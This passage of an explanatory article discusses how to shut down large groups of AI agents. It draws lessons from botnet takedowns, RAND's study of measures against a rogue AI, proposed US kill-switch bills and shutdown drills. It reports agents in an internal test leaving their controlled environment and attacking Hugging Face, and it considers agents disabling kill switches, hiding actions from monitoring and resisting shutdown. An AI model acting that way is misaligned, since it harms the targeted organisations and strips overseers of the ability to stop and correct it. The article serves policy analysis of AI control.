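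How a team communicates can matter as much as its size. When eight agents all saw each other's guesses, telling them to take those guesses more seriously raised average accuracy from 54% to 81%. When agents talked in pairs, trusting each other too much made the results worse. Mixed teams of GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 agents did better than teams of either model alone, probably because the two models misread the flags in different ways. When a manager decided without seeing any of the flag, GPT-5.4 was right 57% of the time and GPT-4o about 48%.

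Other experiments from 2026 also give no universal limit. *Physics of Agents* (August 2026) describes some groups that hold only weak opinions, some that divide into camps and some that reach a consensus. ScienceAlert's *1000 AI agents started agreeing without anyone telling them to* reports that Giordano De Marzo and colleagues found that more capable models can stay coordinated in groups of 1,000 or more.

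In another study, pairs of agents chose words and received a reward when their choices matched. NERDS, a research group at the IT University of Copenhagen, reports that groups running the same model could settle on opposite outcomes just because one group was larger. According to *More different when AI agents work together study suggests*, from City St George's, the group size at which behaviour changes depends on the model and the decision. Agents in this game could succeed by agreeing on any word, unlike a team that has to name the correct flag.

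## Stopping a network that survives losing members

Spare components make a network harder to stop. Police forces have met this problem most often with botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers that criminals control remotely. A botnet constantly loses computers as owners repair or replace them, but it keeps working because it infects new ones. Authorities have still taken whole botnets away from their operators, and their methods are relevant to the newer question of how to stop a large group of AI agents.

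### Two botnet takedowns

GameOver Zeus appeared in 2011 and stole bank passwords. The law firm Hunton cites estimates of 500,000 to one million infected computers, about a quarter of them in the United States. Criminals also used it to spread CryptoLocker, a program that locked victims' files and demanded a ransom. Earlier versions of the Zeus software received commands from central servers, which security companies could find and block, according to MajorGeeks' *'Operation Tovar' disrupts GameOver Zeus botnet and Cryptolocker*. GameOver Zeus had no single point of failure because any infected computer could pass instructions to the others, according to the law firm Alston & Bird.

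On 30 May 2014, police forces and private companies from several countries took over the network under a US court order, which the security company CrowdStrike helped carry out (CrowdStrike, *GameOver*, 2014). The main step, according to Sophos, was to redirect the infected computers to a "sinkhole", a destination the criminals did not control. The authorities also seized CryptoLocker's central servers, and US prosecutors charged one of the network's administrators. The computers were still infected, so the Shadowserver Foundation, which took part in the operation, collected data on them to help warn their owners.

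Monitoring data from Poland showed a clear effect within days, and Virus Bulletin (2014) judged the operation successful so far. Less than two months later, a new strain appeared that shared about 90% of the original code but lacked the peer-to-peer design that had made the first network hard to stop.

Emotet also began as a tool for stealing bank details, in 2014. Its operators later sold access to infected computers to other criminals, who used it for theft and ransom (ASIS International's *Global Law Enforcement Effort Takes Down EMOTET*). According to ITPro's *Europol takes down 'dangerous' Emotet botnet*, Emotet depended on several hundred servers, which investigators spent nearly two years mapping. In January 2021, authorities from eight countries took control of this infrastructure in one coordinated action (Eurojust's *World’s most dangerous malware EMOTET disrupted through global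 action*, 2021).

The police then redirected the infected computers to their own servers, which sent out an update that deactivated Emotet. Arete's *Good Europol Hunting* (2021) notes that the update was for infected computers that still connected to the seized servers, so a computer that stayed switched off would have missed it. Ukrainian police identified two participants (OCCRP's *Europol*, 2021). Emotet returned in November 2021, about ten months after the takedown.

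| | GameOver Zeus, 2014 | Emotet, 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 500,000 to one million infected computers | Several hundred control servers, with many more infected computers |
| Structure | Infected computers pass instructions to each other | Infected computers connect to control servers |
| Main action | Redirected the infected computers | Took over the servers and deactivated the software |
| Operators | Charges against an administrator | Two participants identified in Ukraine |
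| Return | New strain in less than two months | New activity after about ten months |

### Why cleaning computers one by one is too slow

Like a honeybee colony, a botnet has a stable size equal to the number of new members per day multiplied by the average time each lasts. If criminals infect 5,000 computers a day and each stays infected for 100 days, the botnet settles at 500,000 computers. A cleaning campaign that cuts the average infection to 50 days shrinks the botnet to 250,000, which is still enough to steal from many people, and the botnet grows back when the campaign ends.

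Splitting up the network by removing computers at random would be harder still. By the formula for random networks, a network whose computers have 20 links on average breaks into small, disconnected groups only after losing 95% of its members, or 475,000 of the 500,000. Removing the best-connected computers first works well against networks with hubs, but a network whose members all relay instructions may have no hubs.

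The two operations avoided this problem by targeting something that all the infected computers shared, which for Emotet was the servers. GameOver Zeus had no common server, but its computers ran the same software and followed the same rules for finding each other, so a method that redirected one could redirect the rest. In effect, the police caused a common-cause failure, which extra members don't protect against.

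Investigators mapped Emotet's servers first and then seized them together, which left its operators little to rebuild from. If they had seized the servers one at a time over two years, the operators could have replaced each one and moved the rest. The update dealt with the infected computers before anyone could regain control of them.

Neither operation removed everyone who could write or run the software, which is probably why both names returned. The longer gap after Emotet might reflect the deactivating update, the police searches or the criminals' circumstances, but two cases are too few to tell. Most of the published accounts come from organisations that took part and had reason to present the operations as successes. The Polish data are better evidence, but they cover only the first few days.

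### What a group of hosted agents depends on

In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work separately coordinated with each other, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models (Homeland Security Newswire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down*). These numbers don't show how many agents the group could have lost and still carried out the attack. It went ahead without the other 500, but the 700 may have included a few that all the rest depended on, or hundreds that contributed nothing. To find out, someone would have to remove agents and measure what the others still achieved, as biologists did with ants.

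Having many agents protects a network less if they all depend on the same few things. In a hosted group, the model runs on its provider's computers, and an agent has to send a request there before every action it chooses. If the provider stops answering, all the agents stop choosing actions, whether there are 1,200 of them or one. A hosted model may have no single machine to unplug. Vox points out that models such as Claude and ChatGPT already run across several data centres. But one company controls each service across all its data centres.

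An agent also needs accounts and credentials to act outside the conversation. The software around the model, called a harness, connects it to files, accounts and tools, so cutting those connections limits the agent even while the model is still running. Agents that divide up a job usually need a shared record of it, and the owner of that record can lock it.

The situation changes if many people have copies of the model's weights, the parameters that training produced. Some developers publish their models' weights, and thieves could copy unpublished ones.

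| What the agents need | Hosted model | Widely copied weights |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The provider can stop answering all agents at once | No single company can withdraw it |
| Computing power | The provider controls it | Each owner of suitable hardware has to act separately |
| Accounts | The services that issued them can revoke them | The same |
| Shared records | The owner can lock them | The same, unless other copies exist |

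Copying therefore removes the most useful point of control but leaves others. A large model still needs expensive chips and electricity, and anyone using copies to attack a bank still has to get into the bank. Stopping every copy is difficult because many separate people must cooperate. Suppose that copies run in 1,000 places and that each owner has a 99% chance of shutting theirs down when asked. On average ten copies keep running, and the chance that all of them stop is about 0.004%. The shutdown has still succeeded if the task needs 500 copies working together, but it has failed if one copy is enough for the task.

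### Global measures against a rogue AI

The research organisation RAND examined this second case. Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, assumed an AI that had spread around the world and posed an imminent and catastrophic threat. He looked at three drastic measures that a country could in principle take quickly and without waiting for others:

- Exploding nuclear weapons high above the ground, to produce an electromagnetic pulse that damages electronics.
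- Shutting down the Internet worldwide.
- Releasing specialised AI tools to fight the rogue AI.

Deep News' *No "Ultimate Weapon" Against AI?* (2025), a summary of the study, concludes that none of the three is reliable, citing great uncertainty, catastrophic side effects and severe practical obstacles. The first two, like the botnet takedowns, act on something that all the copies share. Police could take Emotet's servers without harming anyone else because only criminals used them. But hospitals, water companies and food suppliers use the same electricity and Internet as the AI, and they might fail before it did. The Internet is also hard to switch off because it has many owners and routes.

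Vermeer's study is a preliminary look at extreme cases. A poor result for these three options doesn't rule out less drastic ones, such as persuading the owners of the largest data centres to act together, though the owners would still need to know what to shut down. In a RAND exercise, participants played senior US security officials responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. A key need was to work out who or what was responsible before they could shape an international response (RAND's *Infinite Potential*).

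### Bills that would require an off switch

US legislators have concentrated on hosted systems, where a shutdown is most practical. On 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the US House of Representatives. It covers an AI system only if its training used more than $100 million worth of computing power, the company offers it to others, and the company earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The company would have to be able to stop the model from answering requests, cut off users and shut the system down.

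The bill would also give the Secretary of Homeland Security power to order a company to act after a "covered incident". An incident qualifies if an AI system sabotages an instruction to shut down, hides its actions from monitoring, or pursues a goal that its developer and operator did not intend. Unintended behaviour that kills at least ten people or does $100 million of economic damage qualifies too. An emergency order would work like this:

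1. The Secretary consults the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, and determines that an incident has occurred.
2. The Secretary orders a response in proportion to the danger, which may be as mild as suspending one account or as severe as a full shutdown.
3. The company carries out the order, keeps the model's weights and records, warns users where it can, and confirms that it has complied.
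4. The department checks, for example by inspecting the site.
5. The company can ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but the order remains in force. If the Secretary does not reply within five days, the request fails. The company can also go to a federal appeals court.

Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that the company, not the government, operates the switch. A company that defies an order pays up to $20 million a day, which is about fifteen times what the smallest company covered earns from the system daily. But a company that earns $50 billion a year from its AI takes in $137 million a day, so it would lose more by complying with a full shutdown than by paying the fine. However, the department could also ask the Attorney General to take the company to court.

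In the Senate, the Republican John Kennedy proposed a simpler law, the AI Emergency Button Act. Anyone selling an advanced AI model in the United States would have to build in a kill switch, and the company alone would decide when to use it. On 16 September he asked for unanimous consent, a fast procedure that a single senator can block, and Rand Paul, another Republican, blocked it (Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026)). Paul wanted a bipartisan committee to study the risks first. Kennedy replied that another study would only cause delay.

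### Practising a shutdown

An off switch that nobody has tried may not work. Homeland Security Newswire proposes that organisations hold stand-down drills before giving agents access to any system. In a drill, the organisation tells its agents to stop, then checks that they can no longer reach its systems and that all their activity has stopped. The second check matters because an agent may have started a program or placed an order that continues without it.

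The proposal calls for testing the agents as a team, since tests of single agents can miss what they do together. If each agent has a 99.9% chance of stopping properly, a test of one agent will almost always succeed, but in a group of 700 there is about a 50% chance that at least one keeps running. A team drill can also reveal dependencies that single-agent tests would miss, such as two agents that use the same password, so that cancelling one agent's access either fails or stops both.

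With a small change, the same drill could provide the measurement missing from the July case. The organisation could stop a tenth of the agents, then a third, then half, and each time record how much of an ordinary, harmless task the others still complete. That would show whether stopping some of the agents helps or whether only a complete shutdown works.

Like Netflix's deliberate failures, a drill may come at a harmless moment, and agents that obey then might not obey when stopping means failing at their task. A good drill therefore cuts off access from outside without relying on the agents' cooperation. The organisation also needs to know which agents it has. The Stop Rogue AI Act, which two House members announced in September, would ask NIST to develop methods for finding, tracking and controlling agents (WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*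 (2026)).

### Objections to the bills

Jason Rebholz, who runs Evoke Security, says in IT Brew's *Why an AI 'kill switch' is complicated* that a universal kill switch is close to impossible today, and compares it to shutting down the Internet globally. He is right, but the House bill would only require each large company to be able to stop its own system. Rebholz recommends that organisations control their own agents and defend themselves against everyone else's.

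IT Brew also raises the possibility that an agent clever enough to escape its limits could disable the switch. This is a serious objection to any switch the agent can reach. The bill only makes such sabotage grounds for an emergency order, which is little help if the switch no longer works. Controls outside the agent are better. For example, operators can give each agent short-lived credentials, so that it loses access without a stop signal unless somebody renews them. But healthy agents also lose access if the renewals fail, as Amazon's machines lost their leases in October 2025.

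People also disagree about who should decide to shut a system down. A company knows its own system and can act within minutes, but it loses money by switching it off. A government department lacks that conflict of interest, but it may know less and take longer. Under the House bill, three senior officials have to confer before the Secretary can issue an order. In *What is an "AI swarm"*, Ayham Boucher of Cornell University told CBS News that agents can settle on a plan much faster than human experts can be assembled. The department's power is therefore more useful against a company that refuses to act than against an attack already under way, which the company would have to stop by itself.

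Paul mainly objected that AI will be part of so many services that a broad rule could reach search engines and medical software. He asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into the software that analyses prescriptions. The House bill's cost and revenue limits would spare a small medical company, but if the company's software runs on a large company's model, stopping the model also stops the software. The bill therefore tells the department to consider gentler steps first, such as slowing the system down, disabling one ability or moving users to a backup or an earlier version. An earlier version is a good backup only if it doesn't have the same fault. A model from a different company would be safer, but somebody has to pay to keep it ready.

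The House bill might not have applied to the incident that prompted it. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill excludes incidents during structured testing and covers only systems that a company offers to others. The July attack began in an internal test of a model that OpenAI had not released. The test arguably ended when the agents left their controlled environment, but the model was still unreleased. Another House bill, the Frontier Act, comes closer to applying because it would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a company's AI development if the company's actions present an imminent catastrophic risk.

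Published weights are a larger gap. The bill applies to companies that run a system as a service, and it mentions how weights are released only as something the department should consider when updating the definitions. Lieu argued for passing the bill quickly by pointing to closed-weight models, whose developers keep the weights private, and which he said were already hacking other companies (Rep. Ted Lieu's office's *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026)). Starting with these models is reasonable because their developers can still switch them off. But requiring a company to keep a switch does not enable it to shut down copies on other people's computers.

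By late November 2026 the AI Kill Switch Act was still with the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wanted a vote before the current Congress ends on 3 January. If that fails, he will be in a stronger position in the next Congress, because Democrats will control it and have elected him to their House leadership. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reported on 4 December that legislators were discussing a kill switch among other ideas but had not agreed on what to put in a final law. President Trump, who prefers that the industry police itself, could veto any bill they pass.
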